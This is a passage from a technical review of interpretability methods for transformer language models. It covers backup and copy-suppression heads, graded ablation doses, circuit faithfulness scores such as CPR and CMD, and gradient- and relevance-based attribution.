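Re-measuring alone can miss a group's role in the repair. In the 1B model without freezing, the suppressors' contribution hardly changed, while the other heads' contributions rose by 1.11, mostly because of one backup head. Yet freezing that head raised the effect by only 0.10, and freezing the suppressors as well raised it by another 0.94, so the suppressors were also involved. The most likely explanation is that the suppressors weaken only when the backup head fails, because as long as it restores the right name's lead, they have as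 much to suppress as before.

The problem is different in larger models, where the net change in head contributions understates the protective response. At 12B, the contributions of all the remaining heads outside the suppressor group rose by a net 0.07, but freezing the 34 main responders caused a drop of 0.30. The net figure hides any cancellation among the responses and leaves out the responders' influence on later components. Larger models therefore still have protective responses, even though more of the damage reaches their output.

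At 2.8B, freezing both groups produced an effect of 1.770, twice the removed contribution. If no component had responded, the effect would have been about 0.888, apart from normalization, so the components that remained free must have made the damage worse. Losses from freezing can add up to more than there was to repair, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Gupta and colleagues also tried a narrower intervention, deleting the copying heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressors' contributions still rose, but the backups' stayed about the same or fell slightly. So the suppressors read the copied name directly, while the backups seem to respond to some wider change in the model. McDougall and colleagues also found that the two kinds of head read different signals.

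The study's practical concern is compression, which saves memory by storing weights less precisely or deleting parts of a model. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the copying heads' weights to 4 bits, 55% of the lost contribution reached the output in the 410M model and 91% in the 12B model. In the OPT family, the share rose from 41% in the 125M model to 98% in the 6.7B model. A compression method that looks harmless in a small model may therefore have done damage that the rest of that model compensated for.

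### When joint damage exceeds the sum

A simpler way to look for replacement is to compare a group's joint effect with its members' separate effects. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, did this in ten four-layer transformers trained to sort short lists of numbers and tested on longer ones. Ye selected components that had large gradients but little effect when ablated alone. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of a model's selected components together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the single ablations and concludes that the components compensate for one another.

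The factor of 14 overstates the interaction because it divides the joint drop by the average single drop instead of the sum. Ye's counts give about 3.5 selected attention heads per model. Their separate effects would add up to about 11 points, so the joint drop is closer to four times the sum. Ye also selected components partly because their single effects ranked low, which biases the denominator downwards.

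The results vary widely between the ten models. In one, ablating a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating the whole group lowered it by only 14, less than the sum of the single drops. In two others, ablating the group brought accuracy from above 70% to zero. In two models, ablating a single component raised accuracy slightly on average. For those two, some of the excess of the joint drop over the sum could come from coupled opposition, which produces the same pattern as redundancy.

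The choice of output measure may explain part of the rest. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, and all-or-nothing scores can make it look as if there is an interaction when there is none. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies models that sometimes answer questions about images from prior knowledge instead of the picture, has a similar difficulty because it counts changed answers. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any single head did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%.

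Heads whose effects simply add could also produce these percentages, which the paper treats as a measure of redundancy. If an answer leads by 3 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.2 logits to that lead, removing any one head doesn't change the answer, but removing all 21 lowers the lead by 4.2 logits and changes the answer. The single ablations lowered the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Comparing the joint reduction with the sum of these separate reductions would show whether the heads replace one another.

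Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for distinguishing living from non-living things in each of four models, then repeated the search on what was left. The new circuits reproduced almost none of the behaviour. The paper notes that a backup spread over many more connections, or one that can only be found with different data, could still exist.

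### Choosing the group and its controls

A group should consist of components that do the same job, but it need not include all of them. On IOI, Gong and colleagues found that CoAx identified the backup heads about as well with only one or two of the three name movers as with all three. Unrelated heads did more harm than missing ones. Adding one to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

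Group size also affects which mechanism seems to matter. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, the suppressors subtract 0.41 logits in the clean run. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten copying heads, the suppressors subtracted 0.32 logits less, and other components made up another 0.51. Little suppression remained to be lifted, so when they removed twenty or more heads, the other components made up at least twice as much as the suppressors did. An analyst who tested only large groups would underestimate the role of suppression.

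When comparing models, the groups removed should have equal total contributions rather than equal numbers of heads, because the ten strongest copying heads contribute 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. Gupta and colleagues therefore used 1,000 prompts to adjust the groups until removing each one took away about the same amount of contribution, then measured the results on 2,000 new prompts.

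A control for removing a group of heads should disturb the model as much as removing the group does, because any large disturbance might change later heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, overall change in the output, and depth in the model. When these sets served as the primary set, CoAx recovered the backups at an AUC of about 0.40, worse than chance. The result for the name movers therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the removal disturbs the model. The S-inhibition heads, which feed the name movers, gave an AUC of 0.69.

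Random sets of the same size are a weaker control, but they can still show that a claim is overstated. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with the eight top-scoring heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers along with the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, versus 1.24 when eight random heads replaced the top-scoring ones. The selected heads came only 0.25 closer than the random ones, on a task where the whole margin is 2.57.

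Freezing needs its own controls. Gupta and colleagues froze heads that had hardly responded, which should have little effect, and replaced clean outputs with identical clean outputs, which should change nothing. One random set isn't enough here either, because the loss from freezing eight random heads in Gong and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.37.

The output measure should be able to register damage. Huang warns that accuracy can't fall below its floor and is too coarse near its ceiling, which is another reason to use a logit difference. Huang also found that an effect can replicate on new data even when its apparent specificity to one task does not, so the analyst should repeat both the ablation and its matched control on other tasks.

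## Varying a component's strength to see whether opposition was already there

Deleting a component compares the model with and without it. If a later component's effect rises, this comparison can't always show whether the later component was already opposing the deleted one or was inactive until the deletion. Freezing the later component has the same limitation because it compares the same two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead weaken a component step by step until its signal has reversed, and measure later components at each step.

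### The dose axis

The method needs pairs of matched prompts with opposite right answers. In the main experiment, a model judges whether a statement is true or false, and the two statements in a pair differ only in the attribute they assert. Ahmad and colleagues call the component they vary the core. If its activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on the partner prompt, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2},$$

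where $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of +1, the core keeps its clean value. At 0, it takes the value halfway between the two prompts, which favours neither answer. At −1, it takes its value from the partner prompt and so supports the wrong answer. Doses below −1 exaggerate the reversed signal.

A later component's effect at a given dose is how much the right answer's margin over the wrong one falls when the component's activation is replaced with its activation on the partner prompt. The core gets the same dose on the partner prompt, relative to that prompt's own clean value. A positive effect means the component supports the right answer. At dose 0, the core has the same value on both prompts, so any remaining effect must come from information that reached the later component by another route.

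Between +1 and −1, the measured effects lie close to a line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

"Own" is the effect at the neutral dose, and $\gamma$ is the gain, the part that varies with the core. They correspond to the independent and coupled parts that pairwise ablation can separate. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

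For example, a component might have an own part of −0.2 and a gain of −0.7. In the clean run, its effect is −0.2 − 0.7 = −0.9, so it opposes the right answer. At the neutral dose, its effect is −0.2, so it still opposes the right answer. Below a dose of about −0.29, it supports the right answer, and at −1 its effect is +0.5. The component responds to the core in the same way at every dose, and it supports the right answer at these doses only because the core now supports the wrong one.

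The table compares this component with two invented ones that have no effect in the clean run.

| Later component | Dose +1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already opposing (own −0.2, gain −0.7) | −0.9 | −0.55 | −0.2 | +0.15 | +0.5 |
| Silent, responds gradually (own +0.7, gain −0.7) | 0 | +0.35 | +0.7 | +1.05 | +1.4 |
| Silent, switches on | 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

All three effects rise by 0.7 between the clean run and the neutral dose, so the size of the rise doesn't distinguish them. The clean effect distinguishes the first component from the other two, but only the intermediate doses separate the second from the third. A negative gain therefore doesn't show that a component opposed the right answer before the ablation. To show that, the sum of own and gain must be negative.

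### Four models judging statements

Ahmad and colleagues ran the test on instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 478 to 598 pairs per model. They kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. The core was a single MLP neuron in Llama and two neurons in each of the others. Swapping the core to its partner value lowered the margin, summed over both statements, by 52.7% to 56.6%. The swap reverses the core's signal instead of only removing it, so if the response is linear, setting the core to neutral would lower the margin by about half as much, a little over a quarter, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

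They then measured 81 later directions, each a fixed vector that the model adds to the residual stream in varying amounts. Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest came from attention heads or from combinations of neurons. The gain was reliably negative for 52 directions, reliably positive for 16, and not reliably different from zero for the other 13.

The test behind Ahmad and colleagues' count of 68 covers only the slope, although they describe the 68 as following the line. Evidence for the shape comes from doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which they measured after fitting the lines to +1, 0 and −1. The lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new points better, and so did a quadratic curve. The response is therefore smooth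 and slightly curved, and a line approximates it well. Beyond −1 the response levels off, and the line no longer applies.

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes words such as "wrong", is one of the clearest cases. Its gain is −0.727, and its own part is −0.33 on true statements and −0.10 on false ones.

| Dose | True statements, line | True statements, measured | False statements, line | False statements, measured |
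|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.06 | −1.42 | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| −1 | +0.40 | +0.47 | +0.62 | +0.61 |

The neuron's effect, summed over the two kinds of statement, goes from −2.1 in the clean run to +1.1 when the core's signal is fully reversed. Ahmad and colleagues highlight a larger change, from −2.1 to +3.9, but the +3.9 comes from a dose of −7, far outside the range of natural activations. Normalization can't explain the change of sign, as the earlier check on rescaling showed.

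The lines also show how much of each direction's clean effect depends on the core. Among the 47 directions with a reliably measured clean effect, the median share that depended on the core was 39%. So for a typical direction, more than half of the clean effect comes through other routes and would remain if the core were removed.

Most of the counterweights oppose the right verdict in the clean run. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, own plus gain is negative for 27 of the 34 counterweights and positive for the other seven. In Llama, many of the sums are too close to zero to classify. For example, neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an own part of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093, so the line gives a clean effect of +0.002. The neuron begins to support the verdict as the core weakens, as a silent backup should, but it counts as a counterweight because its gain is negative.

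It is not known how common counterweights are in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions from the weights, keeping those that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "fake". This avoids selecting them for their response to ablation, but it leaves out directions whose words are hard to interpret, and the ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to this selection. All these results also come from one task, measured at one answer position. The pattern does not depend on instruction tuning, though, because the same directions respond in the base versions of the four models.

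### What the weights predict

If a coupling exists before any ablation, the model's weights should contain some trace of it. Ahmad and colleagues compared the core's write vector with the vectors through which each later direction reads the residual stream. They scored each match against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Directions with better matches tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

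The match predicts the size of the gain but not its sign, so an analyst can't use it to tell a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with the clean effect (0.68 to 0.86), so it may not predict the gain specifically. The match doesn't distinguish standing opposition from a silent backup either, because a backup that responds to the core's removal must also detect the core somehow, and its weights could show the same match.

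### Why the replacement value matters

The dose axis also helps explain why different kinds of ablation give different results. Replacing the core's activation with any value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'} .$$

The table shows this calculation for two pairs of prompts. Both pairs have a midpoint of 2, but the core distinguishes the prompts much more strongly in the first pair.

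| Replacement | Value | Dose if the clean values are 3 and 1 | Dose if they are 2.1 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| Mean over a reference set | 2.2 | +0.2 | +2 |
| Resampled from a prompt with the same answer | 2.9 | +0.9 | +9 |
| Resampled from a prompt with the opposite answer | 1.1 | −0.9 | −9 |

For the first pair, mean ablation nearly neutralizes the core, while zero ablation reverses its signal twice over. Resampling nearly preserves or nearly reverses the signal, depending on the donor prompt. For the second pair, even the mean falls well outside the natural range. Choosing an ablation method does not fix the dose, which depends on the activations and changes from prompt to prompt.

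Real components show the same spread. On the verdict task, Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. On the IOI task, they calculated the doses for two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. The median dose of mean ablation was neutral for both heads, but its dose fell outside −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for L9H6 and on 8% for L9H9. Two studies could therefore use mean ablation on the same task and still test quite different changes if they ablated different heads.

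Averaging over prompts with both answers removes some of this variation. When the analyst puts one fixed value into both prompts of a pair, the doses are equal and opposite. In the table's first pair, zero ablation gives doses of −2 and +2, so it reverses the core's signal on one prompt and doubles it on the other. The core then no longer distinguishes the prompts, and a linear component keeps only its own part. A fixed replacement can therefore end a component's coupled opposition, but only an intervention that treats the two prompts differently, such as a swap, can turn that opposition into support. If a component starts to support the right answer after an ordinary mean ablation, some of that support must come from a route other than the core.

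### The IOI heads

Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had already chosen and labelled the heads. They used L9H6 and L9H9 together as the core, and 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so they can respond to the core. Seven of them had a reliable gain and a roughly linear response.

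| Head | Group | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Fits the line |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Fits the line |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Fits the line |
| L11H6 | Backup name mover, by Ahmad and colleagues' labels | −0.058 | Fits the line |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Fits the line |
| L11H9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Fits the line |
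| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Fits the line |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | Curved |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | Flat |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | Flat |

All seven gains are negative. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, has a gain seven times as large as the next largest. This agrees with the group ablations, where reduced suppression was at least as important as backup on this task.

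L11H10's effect falls and then rises as the dose changes. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it responds to the core mostly through L10H7, a head one layer earlier that also changes with the dose. When they added L10H7 to the core, and so set its value too, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its gain almost quadrupled in magnitude, from −0.07 to −0.27 in a matched comparison. A head can therefore seem to lack a simple response because the core affects it through another head.

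Ahmad and colleagues conclude from the seven negative gains that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active in the intact model. This is convincing for L10H7 and L11H2, since both oppose the right name in the intact model. But the name mover L10H0 helps the right name there, and L10H2 and L10H10 also help it slightly, at least with the corrupted prompts that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used. These three heads help more as the core weakens, so they oppose changes in the core's signal but not the right answer. Their response is therefore closer to backup, even if it is gradual.

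Part of L11H2's response is also closer to backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the head ends up supporting the correct name once all three name movers are removed. The name movers' signal may have masked this support in the clean run.

Across the ten heads, the gain correlated at 0.82 with how well the core's output matched a head's query weights. The correlations for the key and value weights were slightly negative and not significant. This is what we'd expect if the name movers mainly influence where later heads attend, but ten heads are weak evidence for a general rule. Which heads pass also depends on the reference run. When Ahmad and colleagues used the one from their verdict experiments, all ten heads had reliable gains, although the lines predicted new doses less well.

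### Standing opposition or recruited backup?

Gong and colleagues, whose co-ablation method searches for silent backups, describe ablation as activating dormant components. Ahmad and colleagues reply that the response was already there and ablation only releases it. Both descriptions can fit the same component. To prove that a silent backup is undetectable in the intact model, Gong and colleagues write the backup's effect as $(1-q)w$, where $q$ is 1 with the primary set present and 0 without it. Gradually lowering $q$ would raise the effect linearly from zero to $w$, so a perfectly silent backup would count as a counterweight.

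A straight line also doesn't rule out a switch, because the measurements are averages over hundreds of prompts. If a component switches on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt, and those doses are spread evenly between +1 and −1, the average effect will be a straight line even though no single prompt shows one. The same problem affects another graded test, in which Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six IOI heads in steps from their clean activations to their corrupted ones. INT, their measure of how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but it was also averaged over prompts.

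Unlike recruited backup, standing opposition can repair only a limited amount, because a component can restore only what it was subtracting. Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest copying heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The copy-suppression heads lowered the right name less with each removal, and by the tenth they were barely lowering it, so any further repair has to come from elsewhere. The largest Pythia model has much less suppression to remove, so the correct explanation can differ between models on the same task.

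The standing suppression may exist to correct an overshoot. Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to the stream after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, the average preference for the right name over the wrong one rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell back. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The overshoot also depends on the comparison, because when Gupta and colleagues compared the right name with the average of all other tokens, the average score peaked at the last layer in every model.

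To decide between the two accounts for a given component, an analyst would need to measure its effect on individual prompts at small steps away from the clean run. Lowering the dose from 1 to 0.8 should change the effect of a counterweight with a gain of −0.7 by +0.14 on a typical prompt. Under standing opposition, the effect should be negative in the clean run and no higher than zero at the neutral dose. A recruited backup's effect should start near zero and end up positive. If the backup also switches on, its effect should stay flat over the first few steps and then rise abruptly, at a dose that may differ between prompts. A component whose effect starts at zero and rises steadily, like the Mistral neuron's, functions as a backup, although it was coupled to the core from the start.

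Ahmad and colleagues say that a component with almost no coupling in the clean model that responds only under ablation would count against their account, and they do not rule out that such components exist. One candidate is L10H6. Its response to the two-head core was flat in the graded test, but its effect grew by 0.10 logits when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed all three name movers. The third name mover, L10H0, was free to respond in the graded test, which may have made a response from L10H6 unnecessary. Varying all three name movers together would show whether L10H6's effect grows from the first small step or only once most of their signal is gone.

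## Ranking components and building circuits when signs oppose

Joint ablations and graded doses take many runs, so analysts use them on components they already suspect. To search a whole model, they score every component, keep the highest-scoring ones and ablate the rest. The remaining components form a circuit, which the analysts claim is the part of the model that produces the behaviour. Some methods instead score edges, the connections through which one component reads another's output. Either way, analysts have to decide how to treat negative scores.

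### Three rankings of the same scores

Suppose components A to E contribute +6, −5, +3, +2 and −1 to a logit difference of 5, and none of them responds to the others. The usual measure of a circuit $C$ is its faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. In this example $m(\varnothing)$ is zero.

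| Circuit size | Ranked by signed score | Faithfulness | Ranked by absolute value | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.2 | A | 1.2 |
| 2 | A, C | 1.8 | A, B | 0.2 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 2.2 | A, B, C | 0.8 |
| 4 | A, C, D, E | 2.0 | A, B, C, D | 1.2 |
| 5 | All | 1.0 | All | 1.0 |

Ranking by positive score follows the signed order but stops after A, C and D, because it discards every negative score. The resulting circuit has 2.2 times the full model's logit difference because it leaves out the two components that oppose the answer.

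The signed ranking suits an analyst who wants the components that support a token, which Oskin's specificity test also favoured. An analyst who wants to explain why the logit difference is 5 rather than 11 also needs B and E. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes both negative name movers. None of the three rankings will pick up a silent backup, because its score is close to zero.

### Early faithfulness scores

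Researchers used to report the faithfulness of one circuit at one size, and the result depended heavily on how they ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*) retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as recovering 87% of the full logit difference. Ablating edges instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, raised the median to well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them.

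The order of averaging mattered too. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives about 540%, because dividing by 0.1 makes the second percentage very large. Small denominators affect cancellation ratios in the same way. On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and the circuit did not match the model's behaviour on many individual prompts even when the average looked good.

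The right circuit can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer built to run a known algorithm, in which one edge supplies only positional information. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it because it is the same for every input. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of search methods.

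### Two scores for two aims

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed the prompts and the ablation and replaced the single faithfulness figure with two scores. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's edges,

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit performs, so higher is better, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit is from matching the full model, so zero is best. Mueller and colleagues build circuits from signed scores for CPR and from absolute scores for CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an unwanted one.

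In the five-component example, with evenly spaced sizes, the signed ranking gets a CPR of 1.54 and a CMD of 0.74, while the absolute ranking gets 0.78 and 0.38. Both rankings use the same correct measurements, but each does better on the score it is meant for. The signed ranking has the better CPR, where higher is better, and the absolute ranking has the better CMD, where lower is better.

The benchmark approximates the integrals from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. The circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight, and those with 1% or fewer together get less than 2%, so both scores depend little on the small circuits that people usually want to interpret. A ranking whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, and random rankings score about the same.

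The table gives results for the IOI task. Edge patching measures each edge's effect by replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates that effect from a gradient, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns which edges it can ablate while preserving the model's output.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, CPR | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD |
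|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.23 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.03 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

In GPT-2 Small, ranking edges by their signed edge-patching scores produces circuits that average 2.3 times the full model's performance. Ranking the same edges by the absolute value of their scores produces circuits that match the model almost exactly. UGS stays near 1 on CPR because it trains its circuits to preserve the model's output, including the contributions that oppose the answer.

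On Qwen-2.5, EAP probably found the influential edges but got many of their signs wrong. Its CMD, which uses the absolute ranking, is far better than random, but its CPR, which uses the signed one, is no better than random. Reporting only CMD would hide such sign errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses only CMD to test a relevance method on Llama 3.1, so it leaves open whether that method's signs are right.

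The two strongest all-round entries in the table are a hybrid ensemble and GIM (gradient interaction modifications). *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) built the ensemble by combining several gradient methods with a learned mask, and it led the benchmark's public leaderboard on both scores in October 2025. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) introduced GIM in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Over eleven combinations of model and task, GIM's average CPR is 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG, and both have an average CMD of 0.07. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM better distinguishes positive from negative components, a difference that CMD can't measure. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which uses the geometry of the answer tokens, scores about as well as EAP and EAP-IG.

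Edin and colleagues also object that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding negative components, because an absolute ranking puts those components into the circuit and lowers its faithfulness. This does happen in some cases. If five components contribute +2 each and a sixth contributes −5, the correct absolute ranking puts the negative one first and gets a CMD of 1.08, while a method that wrongly ranked it last would get a better score of 0.52. But in the earlier example, a method that underrated B and ranked it fourth would get 0.58, worse than the correct ranking's 0.38. A negative component hurts the score when it enters before the components it offsets, and helps when the circuit is already overshooting. Negative components entering too early could explain edge patching's CMD of 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, although Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples.

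### Where gradients cancel

Replacing every component in turn is expensive. One 1,024-token prompt gives a 70-billion-parameter model about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial n} .$$

Here $n_{\text{clean}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are a component's activations on the clean prompt and on another prompt, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The formula estimates the change in the output, so the estimated effect is the negative of that change.

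The gradient adds up a component's effects along every route to the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP\** that this can hide a component whose direct and indirect effects oppose each other. If a neuron's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, ablating it lowers the output by 1. But if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just a ninth, the two effects cancel in the estimate and the neuron appears to have no effect.

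Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. It then averages the absolute estimates:

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big| .$$

In a 12-layer model where the neuron's whole indirect effect runs through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10 and blocking any other layer gives 0. The score is therefore 10/11, or 0.91, and the neuron returns to the list.

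In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues checked the three neurons that attribution patching had underestimated most and GradDrop had corrected. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so opposing indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why attribution patching underestimated it. GradDrop's benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

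GradDrop's absolute values also discard the sign, so its scores can't rank components by signed effect. Kramár and colleagues use the scores to make a shortlist, then actually patch the top components, which recovers the sign.

Edin and colleagues found another cancellation, inside the attention softmax. Let $a_j$ be a head's attention score for position $j$, $s_j$ the weight that the softmax gives it, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output $z$ with respect to that weight. Then

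$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k) .$$

When two positions hold the same useful information and each gets nearly half the attention, raising one score takes weight from the other, so the gain and loss cancel and the gradient is almost zero. Yet lowering both scores together would damage the output. Each position can make up for the loss of the other, much as backup heads do for name movers. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

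GIM recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, this raises the third position's weight from 0.9% to 6.3%. If the third position holds different information, the differences in the formula no longer vanish.

GIM also holds the normalization scale constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, suppose an input is 3, a query is 4 times the input, and a key is 5 times the input. Setting the input to zero would reduce the product of the query and key from 180 to 0, but without the halving, the gradient-based estimate of that reduction would be 360.

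These two changes seem to matter more than the softmax correction. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn in a related test that ranks input words. Removing the softmax correction often made little difference, while removing either of the others usually hurt performance much more. The softmax correction also assumes that a disturbance reaches all the interacting positions at once. If it reaches only one, the ordinary gradient is the right measure.

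### Dividing relevance by a sum near zero

Relevance propagation passes credit backwards from the output, as Chen and colleagues' method does, and has the same trouble with totals near zero. If inputs $z_1, z_2, \dots$ add up to a unit with relevance $R$, the basic rule gives each input the share $z_i / \sum_k z_k$. Inputs of +10 and −9.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 splits into +100 and −99. The standard stabilizing rule, known as the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to the denominator:

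$$R_i = \frac{z_i}{\sum_k z_k + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\sum_k z_k\big)}\, R .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the shares fall to +10 and −9.9. They sum to 0.1, so 90% of the relevance is lost. Chen and colleagues' floor on the denominator also shrinks the shares but loses relevance. A small sum does not inflate the shares when $R$ is proportional to it. If $R$ is 0.1, for example, the basic rule already gives +10 and −9.9.

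Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put relevance propagation into attribution patching. They keep the change in activation and replace the gradient with a propagation coefficient $\rho$:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n_{\text{other}} - n_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \rho(n) .$$

On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, attribution patching's estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP takes about the same amount of compute. But both methods estimate the effect of replacing one component at a time, so even a perfect estimate would still miss the same effects as single ablation.

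The choice of rule also affects opposing components. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the epsilon rule for linear layers as a way to reduce noise, and the gamma rule as a way to emphasize positive contributions over negative ones. The gamma rule is therefore poorly suited to finding suppressors. Their rules also hold attention weights constant, so credit can't flow back through queries and keys, the route by which the S-inhibition heads act. The method's gains over attribution patching were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

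### A distance that drops both sides

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score each write by how close it lies to the sum it helps to form. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$,

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. A write's importance is its proximity divided by the total over all the writes. A write that points against the sum gets zero, so the method can't show an opposing component at all.

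It can also give zero importance to the component being opposed. Suppose the +10, −7 and +1 are writes with a single entry, so $y$ is 4. The +10 and −7 are 6 and 11 away from the sum. Both distances are more than 4, so both writes get zero. The +1 is 3 away and receives 100% of the importance. A real write has hundreds of entries, and agreement with the sum on some can make up for disagreement on others, but strong cancellation still lowers the importance of components on both sides. The measure also compares each write with the whole stream, not with its effect on one logit, so a head that lowers the right answer's logit can still score well if its write resembles the sum.

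Ferrando and Voita's method traced the IOI task in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for a patching search, and its routes included most of the known heads. Its results on the benchmark were much weaker, as the IOI table shows. This may be partly because the benchmark measures the difference between two prompts, while the method is meant to find everything that contributed to one prediction, including heads that would do the same on any prompt.

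### Large contributions that retrieval could do without

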